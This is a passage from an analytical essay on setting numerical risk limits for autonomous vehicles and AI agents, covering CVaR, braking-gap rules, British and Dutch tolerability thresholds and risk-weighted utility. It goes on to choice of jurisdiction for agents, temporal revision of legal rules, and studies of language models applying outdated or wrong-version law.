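$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\min_c\left\{c+\frac{1}{\beta}\,E[\max(L-c,0)]\right\}\le\kappa.$$

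The minimum occurs when $c$ is the number of deaths at which the worst fraction of years begins, and the other term adds the average excess above that number.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of any death in a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average deaths in the worst 0.1% of years | 1 | 10 |

The last row gives the average number of deaths in the worst 0.1% of years, which is the ten worst years in 10,000. In 10,000 typical years, Policy A produces about 100 years with one death each, so the ten worst average one death. Policy B produces one year with 100 deaths and no deaths in the others, so the ten worst average 10.

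A limit on expected harm cannot distinguish between the two policies. If the town limits the chance of any death to 1 in 1,000, it must reject A and may adopt B. If it instead limits CVaR to 5 deaths, it must reject B and may adopt A. If it imposes both limits, it must reject both policies.

The chance constraint also leaves out how many people die, so Policy B would still pass if its faulty update killed 10,000 people. CVaR leaves out all but the worst years, so Policy A's CVaR would still be 1 if it killed one person every year. The CVaR comparison also depends on $\beta$, because over the worst 1% of years both policies average exactly one death and CVaR does not distinguish them.

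The council's limit on the minibus is a chance constraint on a single trip, so the number of injuries it allows rises with the number of trips. If the service grew from 100 trips a day to 10,000, the same limit would allow an injury about every 2.7 years instead of every 274, although nobody had voted to accept more injuries.

### Tolerance inside a braking figure

Many systems contain no stated limit on risk at all, but their designers still had to decide how much risk to take. In Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into distances and braking rules that a computer can check. One rule is not to hit the car in front, even if that car brakes suddenly. The minimum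 gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\},$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The worst case runs as follows. The front car brakes as hard as $b_f$. The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond and may be accelerating at $a$ during that time. It then brakes at $b_r$ or harder until it stops.

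Take two cars travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, with a one-second response, acceleration of 2 m/s² during it, and maximum braking of 8 m/s² by the front car. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 4 m/s², the gap is

$$15+1+\frac{17^2}{8}-\frac{15^2}{16}\approx 38\text{ metres}.$$

If the designer assumes 6 m/s² instead, the gap falls to about 26 metres. With cars five metres long, one lane can carry about 1,250 cars an hour at the longer gap and 1,740 at the shorter one. The British Highway Code advises a two-second gap, which would be 30 metres, between the two.

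The shorter gap is safe only if the assumption holds. If the front car stops as hard as it can and the rear car manages only 4 m/s², because its tyres are worn or the road is wet, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 22 mph. A designer who chooses 6 instead of 4 has accepted some chance of such a crash so that the road can carry more traffic, without stating a probability.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. If a car assumed that the one ahead could stop instantly, it could always stop in time, but it would need a gap of 52 metres in the example and would hold up traffic. They argue that regulators should set these values, which can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. They prove that no car following the rule will hit another from behind as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, goes further by formally verifying the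 model's distance rules, but neither proof establishes which braking figure a regulator should assume.

Uber's self-driving software contained a similar choice. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) recounts that the software waited one second before braking hard, to rule out a false alarm and let the human driver take over. Just before the impact the car was travelling at 39 mph, fast enough to cover 17 metres in one second. The delay made rides smoother and raised the risk to anyone in the road, but no pedestrian could have known about it or objected.

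### Limits that regulators have published

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, published its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public when someone else imposes the risk. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if whoever creates it has made it "as low as reasonably practicable".

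That phrase adds a second test, which comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An employer must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a better pedestrian sensor would cost the minibus operator £20,000 a year and prevent 0.003 deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, roughly the value that British transport economists use, the benefit is £6,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the sensor, but the British test would reject it only if the disproportion were "gross". At a public inquiry into a nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Executive suggested a threshold of about 2 times the benefit for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones. The sensor costs 3.3 times its benefit, so the operator could refuse it if the risk were low but would have to buy it if the risk were high.

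The British limits are therefore maximums, and the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable continues below them. A planner that treated 1 in 10,000 as a hard constraint and then maximised fares would let risk rise to the limit, which the British approach forbids.

Large accidents get separate treatment. The Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its yearly probability exceeds 1 in 5,000. Dutch planners have long used a much stricter guide value for hazardous sites. An accident killing $N$ or more people, for $N$ of at least 10, should have a yearly frequency no greater than

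$$\frac{10^{-3}}{N^2}.$$

Under the Dutch value, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer, whereas an expected-harm limit would require it to be only ten times rarer. For 50 deaths the Dutch value is 1 in 2.5 million, 500 times stricter than the British limit. Policy B, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths, would stay within the British limit but exceed the Dutch value a thousandfold. Dutch local authorities could accept a higher figure if they justified it. Since 2024, Dutch planning law has relied more on mapped zones around dangerous sites.

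Two wealthy neighbouring countries with good statisticians thus reached very different numbers. This is unsurprising if the square in the Dutch formula expresses how much worse people think it is to lose 100 lives at once than on 100 separate days, since accident records can't establish that. Regulators also wrote the rules with explosions and gas clouds in mind, and left open whether a faulty update that killed 100 people in 100 separate crashes across a town would count as one accident.

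### The careful and competent driver

Britain has so far refused to set a number for the acceptable risk from driverless cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published the draft principles in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026).

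The Law Commissions, the official bodies that reviewed the law, had considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. The competent and careful standard is higher than the average-driver standard, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. When an earlier government consulted on the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they thought it was too low and others because they doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

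The draft describes ten kinds of conduct, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Some respondents had suggested a numerical target instead, for example a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport gave practical reasons for declining:

- British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful results.
- Roads differ in how dangerous they are, and some police collision records are unreliable.
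- Collision figures arrive only after the vehicles are on the road, too late for the decision to authorise them.

These are good reasons not to make a collision target the test for authorisation, but weaker reasons not to publish a target at all. The Act also requires the minister to assess the fleet's safety every year, and by then there will be data on collisions.

Describing conduct also mostly postpones the choice of numbers. An examiner who judges whether a car keeps a "safe margin" in the rain must have some distance in mind, and the engineer who builds the car has to program one. If the principles don't include an assumption about braking, the manufacturer will choose one. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a response from the technology trade association techUK, supports describing conduct rather than setting numbers but asks for further guidance on what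 the principles mean.

The department also expects that if each vehicle drives as safely as a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers are. This holds for ordinary errors but may fail for shared ones. One faulty update could make a million cars commit the same error on the same morning, which does not happen with a million careful drivers. A driving test would not reveal any fault in policy B.

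The consultation has closed, and the final statement needs Parliament's approval. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the government to submit it in 2027, when the government also aims to have the whole Act in force. Passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis with a safety driver behind the wheel since 3 September 2026, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain* (2026).

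### Equal risks that people accept unequally

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already tolerated. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of activities such as skiing, driving and using electricity. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.

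If this is right, one number cannot be right for everyone the minibus might hurt. The passengers chose to board, but the people walking to prayers did not choose to share the road with it, so they might reasonably expect a far lower limit on their risk. The factor of 1,000 is doubtful, because later researchers who reworked Starr's data found that the result depended heavily on how they estimated the benefits. His method also assumes that people accept the risks they live with, but they may not know about those risks or be able to change them.

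Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), 76 members of a civic association in Oregon and their spouses rated the risks, benefits and other characteristics of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns and bicycles. They considered many of the existing risks too high, which counts against Starr's assumption. They tolerated more risk from activities they thought beneficial, and from those they saw as voluntary, familiar and under their control. Slovic's later work grouped such characteristics into two factors, which were how much dread a hazard inspires, including whether it could kill many people at once, and how unknown it is.

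People will probably demand more of a driverless bus than of a human driver, because the bus is new and neither passengers nor pedestrians can control it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that society will want a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. They offer no survey and say they took the figure from standards for air bags and aircraft. By contrast, the British Department for Transport's consultation cites a survey in which safety was not a priority for many respondents, although raising the standard above careful and competent driving could still have increased support considerably.

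Whether a planner should correct these attitudes or respect them depends on the reasons for them. Someone who fears the minibus because she wrongly thinks it hits a pedestrian every week may only need to be told the true rate. Someone who knows the rate and still objects to facing a danger she did not choose is making a claim about how others may treat her, and her objection, unlike the first person's mistake, is a reason to set a lower limit.

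### Whose caution should an agent have?

Clatterbuck and colleagues study the same question for software agents that act on a person's behalf. Two travellers may share the same dislike of waiting at airports and of missing flights, yet one arrives three hours early and the other one hour early. Besides knowing what each traveller values, an agent that books their taxis needs an attitude to risk, which somebody has to supply.

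Standard decision theory evaluates a gamble by its expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* lets a person give more weight to the worst outcomes. Rank the outcomes from worst, $x_1$, to best, $x_n$. Then

$$REU=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i\text{ or better})\big)\,\big(u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big).$$

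The person is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, and weights each improvement on it by the chance $p$ of getting at least that much, adjusted by the function $r$. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%. A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected utility of 4.5, but its risk-weighted value is $-1+0.25\times11=1.75$, so a person with this attitude would rather have 3 for certain than take the toss.

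Being cautious in this sense does not settle the choice between the two minibus policies. If each death counts as $-1$, the function $r(p)=p^2$ gives $-0.0199$ for A and $-0.0200$ for B. They nearly tie because squaring roughly doubles the weight of both small probabilities. Another cautious function, $r(p)=1-\sqrt{1-p}$, gives $-0.1$ for A and $-1$ for B, making B ten times worse. A developer who calls an agent "risk-averse" has therefore told people very little about how it treats rare disasters.

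There are three main candidates for whose attitude the agent should have.

**The user.** Most people are cautious with money. Holt and Laury (2002) found that 56% to 81% of participants in laboratory lotteries were risk-averse, depending on the stakes. An agent that speaks for a person, for example by writing her emails, should arguably act as she would. Clatterbuck and colleagues call this a *proxy agent*. They contrast it with an *off-the-shelf tool*, for which the developer sets the risk attitude and users choose from a menu of tools, as they choose among pension funds.

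Whether an agent should copy a person's attitude to risk depends partly on whether people care about risk itself. An adviser might secretly gamble a cautious client's savings and win. If the client cares only about money, she has lost nothing, and an agent acting for her may use whatever strategy gets her the most of what she wants. But if she also cares about not having her savings put in danger, she has lost something even though she is richer, and the agent should copy her attitude.

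This is a reasonable debate about her own savings, but it has little bearing on danger to other people. A passenger who likes speed has no right to have the minibus drive fast past a school. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept this and would let developers limit what users may choose.

Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the answer depends on whether one takes the view of a single user or of a developer or regulator. A user faces one gamble and can reasonably be cautious about it. A developer or regulator decides for thousands of similar gambles at once, and maximising the average outcome across them almost certainly produces a better total.

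A coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 shows the effect. Many people would refuse one such toss. Over 100 tosses, the expected gain is $12,500 and the chance of ending with a loss is about 7%, so refusing begins to look odd. (The average gain is $125 per toss, not the $250 that Clatterbuck and colleagues give for the same bet.)

The argument works only if the gambles are largely independent. Imagine 10,000 cars, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone this year. If the chances are independent, the fleet will kill one person on average, and the chance of more than three deaths is about 2%. If one shared fault would cause all the deaths, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and otherwise there are none. The average is the same, but having many cars no longer makes the total predictable. Driverless fleets share software, so a regulator has good reason to be risk-neutral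 about ordinary driving errors and cautious about shared faults. Limiting both the expected harm and the CVaR (the average harm in the worst outcomes) would do both.

Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* relies on the principle that someone choosing for others exposed to a risk, without knowing their attitudes to risk, should choose as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a car pool driver needs everyone's permission to set off with broken seat belts in the back, but she does not need permission to arrive late because she was repairing them.

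Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts losses more heavily than missed gains, which already assumes a cautious attitude. A client can also fairly complain if a timid adviser leaves her without a comfortable retirement. The objection is convincing for investments, where the same person stands to gain and lose. It is much less convincing for the minibus, because the pedestrian gains little or nothing when it drives faster. For risks that fall on bystanders, Buchak's principle seems the better guide.

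Developers might also claim a say, since they share responsibility for what their agents do. Clatterbuck and colleagues think proper alignment should respect developers' attitudes as well as users'. But a company that expects somebody else to take the blame has less reason to be careful, so its own tolerance for risk is a poor standard for the public. After the Uber crash, an official investigation criticised the company's safety culture, yet prosecutors charged only the test driver.

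### The same total on different people

The total number of expected deaths doesn't show who bears the risk. Both minibus policies cause 0.01 expected deaths a year. If that risk is spread evenly over 1,000 townspeople, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which would be tolerable under the British limits if the operator had done what was reasonably practicable to reduce it. If it all falls on the 20 people who live at one dangerous corner, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the limit for members of the public.

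A planner that minimises total risk may also move risk onto people who already face the most. For example, if it steers slightly towards a cyclist while passing a lorry, it may protect the vehicle's four passengers by putting the cyclist in more danger. Average risk can therefore fall while cycling becomes more dangerous.

The obvious fix is to set a separate limit for each group $g$, such as $P(\text{injury to someone in } g)\le\delta_g$, and refuse any action that breaks one of them. Under a similar principle in the British draft, self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The solicitors Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, think the draft is too weak here. It asks vehicles to "seek to" minimise risk, whereas the solicitors would require active steps. It also asks vehicles to be "considerate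 around" vulnerable people, which the solicitors consider a lower standard than careful and competent driving.

Group limits may raise the total number of injuries, because the planner can no longer always choose the route with the lowest total. Buchak's theory is one way to weigh this trade-off. She asks what rules people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. A cautious person would give extra weight to the possibility of ending up among the worst off, so the rules should give extra weight to whoever is actually worst off.

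*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that this method can override what everyone wants. In an example with $r(p)=p^2$, one plan gives Ann 7.5 and Bob 20.1. A second plan gives Bob 20 and Ann either 10 or 6, depending on a coin toss. Ann values the toss at $6+0.25\times4=7$, so both people prefer the first plan. But someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob values the first plan at about 10.65 and the second at 10.75, so the method picks the second plan, which neither of them wants. This is a serious problem for using the method as a general formula for public decisions, but less of a problem for the simpler conclusion that a regulator should look at the worst-placed group as well as the total.

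Separate limits still do not account for who benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Most pedestrians also ride buses, so they get something in return for the danger buses pose. If the congregation on Well Street does not ride on holy days, its members bear risk on those days for other people's convenience. A lower probability of harm would make this less serious, but they would still get nothing in return for that risk. Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, add that people can be at risk simply because they depend on someone else's decisions about a system. This gives the people on Well Street a claim to help set the limit, as well as a claim to a low one.

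A number can work as a limit on risk once people have settled how to treat rare disasters, separate groups and involuntary exposure. A public body that has to hear the people exposed should make those choices. Users can reasonably decide for themselves about risks that they alone bear, such as missing a flight.

### Evidence that could change the number

Some of the dispute is factual, and road data could settle part of it. Being 95% confident that a fleet kills fewer than one person per billion hours of driving would take about three billion hours without a death, or 90 billion miles at 30 mph. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention one billion hours, which would not be enough, because a fleet that averages exactly one death per billion hours has a 37% chance of causing none in that time. They add that the count might have to restart whenever the planning software changes.

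Serious injuries are far more common than deaths, so regulators can learn from them much sooner. The British consultation cites research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, in which its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so 56.7 million miles could not have shown much about deaths. Waymo ran the study itself, on American roads, but its separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are the kind of evidence needed to address the objection about distribution. If a fleet in Britain lowered total injuries but injured more cyclists per mile, a single overall limit would be inadequate.

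Road miles are of little use for assessing policy B, since a fleet could drive safely for decades before its one bad update. Regulators would learn more by installing faulty updates in a simulator or on a closed track and measuring how many vehicles fail before the operator notices. An operator that releases each update to 1% of its buses first could greatly reduce the worst case, and this kind of test would show by how much.

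Experiments could also help show whether people's attitudes to risk are mistakes or values. Researchers could give residents the true injury rates, let them question the engineers, and then ask them to choose between policies like A and B, once as individuals facing a single trip and once as a council deciding for the fleet. If most of them dropped their stricter demands after learning the rates, the council could fairly inform people about the risks instead of setting a lower limit. If they kept those demands in both roles, the council would have strong grounds for a separate, stricter limit on risks that people did not choose, even if that made the bus slower.

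## Which jurisdiction's rules apply, and what happens when they change?

Britain and the Netherlands use very different numbers for the acceptable risk of a large accident. A company that runs the same buses in both countries can easily tell which number applies, because each bus is on a road in one country. But a software agent may work for someone in one country, run on a computer in a second and affect a person in a third.

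### One jacket and four countries

Suppose a shop in Osaka uses an AI agent to handle its sales and returns. A company in California developed the agent, which runs on servers in Ireland. A woman who lives in Munich buys a jacket from the shop's German-language website. Ten days after it arrives, she changes her mind and asks to send it back. The shop's terms say that all sales are final.

Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law an agent might follow, and here they give different answers.

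| Possible basis | Place | Must the shop take the jacket back? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer is | California | No, because the shop stated its terms |
| Where the user (the shop) is | Japan | No, for the same reason |
| Where the servers are | Ireland | Yes, within 14 days |
| Where the affected person lives | Germany | Yes, within 14 days |
| Where the agent acts | Unclear | Depends on what counts as acting |

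The answer is the same in Ireland and Germany because both apply the same EU rule on distance selling. Server location is still a poor basis for choosing the jurisdiction, since the developer could reverse the answer by moving the agent to a data centre in Oregon.

Lawyers have long had rules for such cases. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that an AI system must separate the question of which court may hear a dispute from the question of which country's law governs it. In the EU, the Brussels I Recast regulation covers the choice of court and the Rome I regulation covers the choice of law. The buyer can sue in Germany. The shop may choose Japanese law in its terms, but because it aims its sales at German customers, that choice cannot remove the protection German law gives her as a consumer, and the shop has to take the jacket back.

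Suppose a thief copies the buyer's address from the shop's records and she claims damages. According to *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026), people who make a contract can agree on which law governs it, but for harm outside a contract, both EU and Japanese law start from a physical place. Cloud computing makes that place hard to identify, because copies of the address may be in several data centres. A single setting such as "governing law: Germany" could therefore be right for the refund but wrong for the same customer's data leak claim.

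Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law an agent follows. Developers and users have an incentive to prefer whichever law is least demanding for them.

### Working out where a customer is

Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could use live location data, information about the user, and any agreement that specifies which law applies. It could also query a regularly updated legal database for each jurisdiction when it makes a decision, and its developer could put jurisdiction rules in the system prompt. For the jacket, the prompt might state that the law of the customer's home country governs returns. The agent would identify her country as Germany from her billing address and look up the current German rule.

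Each of these steps can fail separately. If she orders from a hotel in Zurich, location data points to Switzerland, although her home determines which rules apply. The rule in the prompt covers only the kinds of claim its author thought of, and the database may be out of date.

An agent without these aids has to guess which rules apply. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots infer a person's jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and that an answer can be fluent and plausible but assume the wrong country. A question in German, for example, may well come from Austria rather than Germany. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recommends that when the jurisdiction or the dates are missing, a system should give limited procedural information and ask for them. An agent that can act on its answer,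 for instance by refusing a refund, has even more reason to ask first.

*CrossLex* (2026) tests whether models confuse one jurisdiction's law with another's. It gives them the same neutral facts under the laws of China, California and Germany, and in one task they have to match each jurisdiction to its conclusion.

### The strictest rule or the local one

The shop could avoid most of this trouble by following the strictest rule everywhere and accepting returns from anyone within 14 days. Suppose it makes 10,000 sales a year, half of them to people with a 14-day right. If 4% of buyers would use such a right and each return costs the shop $15, extending it to the other 5,000 buyers costs

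$$5{,}000\times0.04\times15=3{,}000\text{ dollars a year.}$$

If the agent applies local law instead and wrongly places 3% of the protected buyers in a country without the right, it will unlawfully refuse $5{,}000\times0.03\times0.04=6$ returns a year. The shop must also pay to keep its legal database current. For refunds, following the strictest rule seems worth the cost.

Following the strictest rule everywhere works badly for customs and freedoms. Suppose the minibus company operates in 20 towns, each of which closes a street on eight holy days, all on different dates. If every bus observed every town's dates, each town would have 160 days of closures a year, though its own residents observe only eight of them. A chatbot that followed the strictest law on political speech would refuse to criticise any government, because some government forbids such criticism. People would live under rules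 made by legislatures they cannot vote for, which undermines the main argument for legal alignment.

Sometimes no rule is the strictest. If one country requires a company to delete a customer's records after a year and another requires it to keep them for five, the agent cannot comply with both rules when they cover the same customer.

Following each local rule avoids these problems, but the agent will make mistakes about location, and some users will lie about where they are to get a more lenient rule. It will also obey unjust local laws. A mixed policy seems better, in which the agent follows the stricter rule when doing so has few drawbacks and restricts no one's freedom, and follows local law otherwise.

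Programmers can write a local rule as an exception to a general one. Lawyers call this *derogation*. *Changing Legal Systems* (Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, 2008) uses the term for cases where a regional rule supports a different conclusion from the national rule. In the defeasible logic described earlier, the regional rule overrides the national one within its region.

Which rule takes precedence may also depend on the date. In January 2007, residents of South East Queensland could water their gardens on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays if their house had an odd number, and on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays if it had an even one. The second part of *Changing Legal Systems* represents this as a general ban and two permissions. The day of the week determines whether a permission overrides the ban, so the program needs both the address and the date.

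### Adding, removing and replacing a rule

Nobody can write every future amendment into a program beforehand, so somebody has to revise the rules. If $R$ is the current set of rules, there are three basic operations:

- **Adding** rule $r$ gives $R\cup\{r\}$.
- **Removing** it gives $R\setminus\{r\}$.
- **Replacing** it with $r'$ gives $(R\setminus\{r\})\cup\{r'\}$.

The standard theory of revision, which logicians published in 1985, was about changing beliefs, and Governatori and Rotolo show what goes wrong when it is applied to law. In their example, people with a high income pay the top rate of tax, and Nino has a high income. The conclusions are that Nino has a high income and that the top rate is due. Suppose Nino's income turns out to be lower, so a program deletes the first conclusion and rebuilds the rules from what is left. The remaining conclusion is that the top rate is due, with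 no condition attached, so correcting a fact about one man makes everyone pay the top rate. Revision therefore has to work on the rules themselves rather than on the conclusions drawn from them.

A new rule can also displace an old one without mentioning it. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) lists principles that lawyers use to decide which rule prevails, including that a later rule beats an earlier one and a specific rule beats a general one. These two principles can conflict. If a town exempts ambulances from a street closure in 2015 and bans all vehicles from the street in 2025, the first principle keeps ambulances out and the second lets them in. Unless the town states which rule prevails, a program needs a ranking of the principles.

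### Rosa's flat

There are also two ways to remove a rule. A *repeal for the future*, which Governatori and Rotolo call abrogation, ends the rule but usually leaves its past effects in place. An *annulment* treats the rule as invalid from the start and cancels its effects. The terms vary between countries, and some repeals also cancel some past effects.

Governatori and Rotolo describe a 2006 rule that classes anyone with a yearly income below €5,000 as needy, and another that lets needy people live rent-free in a council house. Suppose a benefits program applies both rules on 1 March 2006 and grants a flat to Rosa, who earns €4,000 a year. The €5,000 rule is removed on 1 June 2007, and the program reviews her case on 1 September.

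If the legislature repealed the rule for the future, Rosa was legally needy in March 2006 and the decision stands. If a court annulled the rule, she was never legally needy and the decision no longer has a legal basis.

Repeal is the harder of the two to program. In the example, new rules in 2007 class people as needy only if they earn less than €3,000, and make needy people eligible for medical aid. Rosa earns too much to qualify, but she will get the aid anyway if the program still uses the "needy" label it stored in 2006. Lawyers may want her to keep her right to the flat but lose the label that gave her that right, so the program has to treat the right and the label differently.

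To annul a rule correctly, a system needs a record of the reasons for each decision. Suppose Rosa was also entitled to the flat because of a disability. In Governatori and Rotolo's logic, annulling a rule marks its conclusion as annulled, along with anything derived from that conclusion. The spread stops at any conclusion that an independent, valid rule also supports, so Rosa keeps the flat even though she loses the label. A program that had recorded only "flat granted" could not determine whether she should keep it. The court's ruling on Robodebt depended on a similar question, because it concerned debts based solely on averaged income.

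After an annulment, the question "What was the law on 1 March 2006?" has two correct answers. A tribunal deciding Rosa's appeal in September 2007 needs the law as it now stands for that day. An auditor asking whether the program worked properly in 2006 needs the law as it stood then. Governatori and Rotolo write $r_t@v$ for the content of rule $r$ at time $t$, according to version $v$ of the legal system. With $t$ fixed at 1 March 2006, the needy rule looks like this:

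| Version of the law, $v$ | If the rule was repealed for the future | If it was annulled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2006 | Needy below €5,000 | Needy below €5,000 |
| 1 September 2007 | Needy below €5,000 | No such rule |

A system therefore has to record both the period a rule governs and when the law contained that version of the rule. A database that overwrites old text loses the first row. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) calls legal time "bitemporal" for this reason, and adds that a norm may enter into force on one date and apply from another.

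Governatori and Rotolo concluded in 2008 that ordinary revision could not handle retroactive changes. But Rotolo showed in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (2010) that, under some restrictions, it could capture significant parts of annulment and repeal. This may simplify the logic, but an appeal like Rosa's still needs the old versions of the rules.

### Rules with a memory

A society can plan some changes to its norms, for example by writing separate peacetime and wartime norms in advance and specifying the event that switches between them. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, call this a *dynamic normative system*. It has a set of normative states $Q$ and a starting state $q_0$. The function $\delta_n(s,q)$ gives the actions forbidden when the world is in state $s$ and the norms are in state $q$, and $\delta_u(q,s)$ gives the next normative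 state. A static system has only one normative state, so the same actions are always forbidden in the same situation.

Static rules are provably inadequate in some cases. Suppose a producer can supply one item at a time, and two customers keep asking for it. If a static rule forbids serving one of the customers when both are waiting, that customer may wait forever. If it forbids neither, the producer may serve the same customer every time. No static rule can therefore guarantee that both customers are eventually served, but a rule that keeps track of whose turn it is can.

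The extra power makes these rules harder to find. In the worst case, the time needed to determine whether suitable dynamic norms exist grows exponentially with the size of the system. Newcomers also have to learn which normative state they are in. A driver who has seen Well Street only on weekdays, for example, would have no evidence that it ever closes.

A planned switch helps only with events that somebody foresaw. In *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, Bench-Capon discusses two trains that share a narrow tunnel. Giving the westbound train priority prevents crashes. But if that train gets stuck inside, the eastbound train may have to enter slowly to rescue its passengers. A designer could add a "train stuck" state that permits this, but a system without one would keep the rescuers out.

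### Updating code, text and weights

When a legislature changes the law in an unforeseen way, how much work it takes to update a system depends on where the rule is stored. The delays below are rough estimates.

| | Rule code | Retrieved text | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people have to do | Translate, test and release the new rule | Add the new text with its dates | Train the model again, at least in part |
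| Likely delay | Days to months | Hours to days | Weeks to months |
| Main cost | Programmers and lawyers for each change | Keeping a complete, dated collection | Computing, and testing the whole model again |
| How an old rule stays in use | Nobody changes the program | The search returns the old version | The model relies on what it learned |

If a system makes 100 decisions a day under the changed rule, a one-day delay in updating it affects 100 decisions, a three-week delay affects 2,100, and a six-month delay affects 18,000. The delay for code can be shorter than the table shows when a legislature publishes a law before it takes effect, because programmers can enter the new rule early with its starting date. Court rulings often come without such notice.

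In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested language models on 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. In one, a tenant sends an email on 20 February 2025 objecting to the termination of his lease. Such an objection required a signed letter until 1 January 2025, when email became sufficient. A model relying on the old rule would tell him that his objection was invalid. Without outside sources, the models did much worse on changes made after their training.

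The opposite mistake is to apply a new rule to old facts. In another question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after a change in August 2017. Prior and colleagues got substantially better answers to both kinds of question by extracting the date of the facts and removing every version of the statute not in force on that date. Open web search helped less reliably and favoured newer law. A model wrote the questions and experts checked them, so real cases may be messier, especially when the relevant date is in dispute.

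Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the second mistake in a larger study of Chinese cases, *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* They collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, some decided under China's 2021 Civil Code and some under the laws it replaced. Nine models had to name the provisions that applied, in the right version. On samples of 100 cases, repeated four times, every model scored above 0.70 out of 1 when the new code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors, after weighting, came from applying the code to cases under the old law.

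The models mostly knew the law. They could usually tell which statute a provision came from, and they scored above 80% on questions about when new law applies to past events. More reasoning did not reliably help, but hints about this issue did. Even a weak hint raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42 at high reasoning effort, though Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.11 at its maximum effort. Both models' makers have since released newer ones. The study also covers only one reform, so its results may partly reflect the Civil Code's prominence in the training data rather than a general preference for new law.

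Prominence in training data could also explain why models apply outdated law after a recent amendment and apply new law to facts that predate it. In both cases, the model may be using the version it saw most often. If so, retraining on new law would correct the first mistake but might worsen the second, because it can make a model forget old law that some cases still need.

When a system searches for law by topic, it will return repealed provisions as readily as current ones, because their wording is just as relevant, and the model may then rely on them. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 questions about EU acts that repeal, correct or extend one another. They tested models with altered source texts, some of which had false dates. The models had difficulty distinguishing useful citations from misleading ones, and larger models were more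 likely to rely on false authority. Most of the models were small or no longer current, but the results are still a good reason to check dates outside the model. The safest arrangement seems to be a dated collection of law and a separate program that removes inapplicable versions before the model receives any text.

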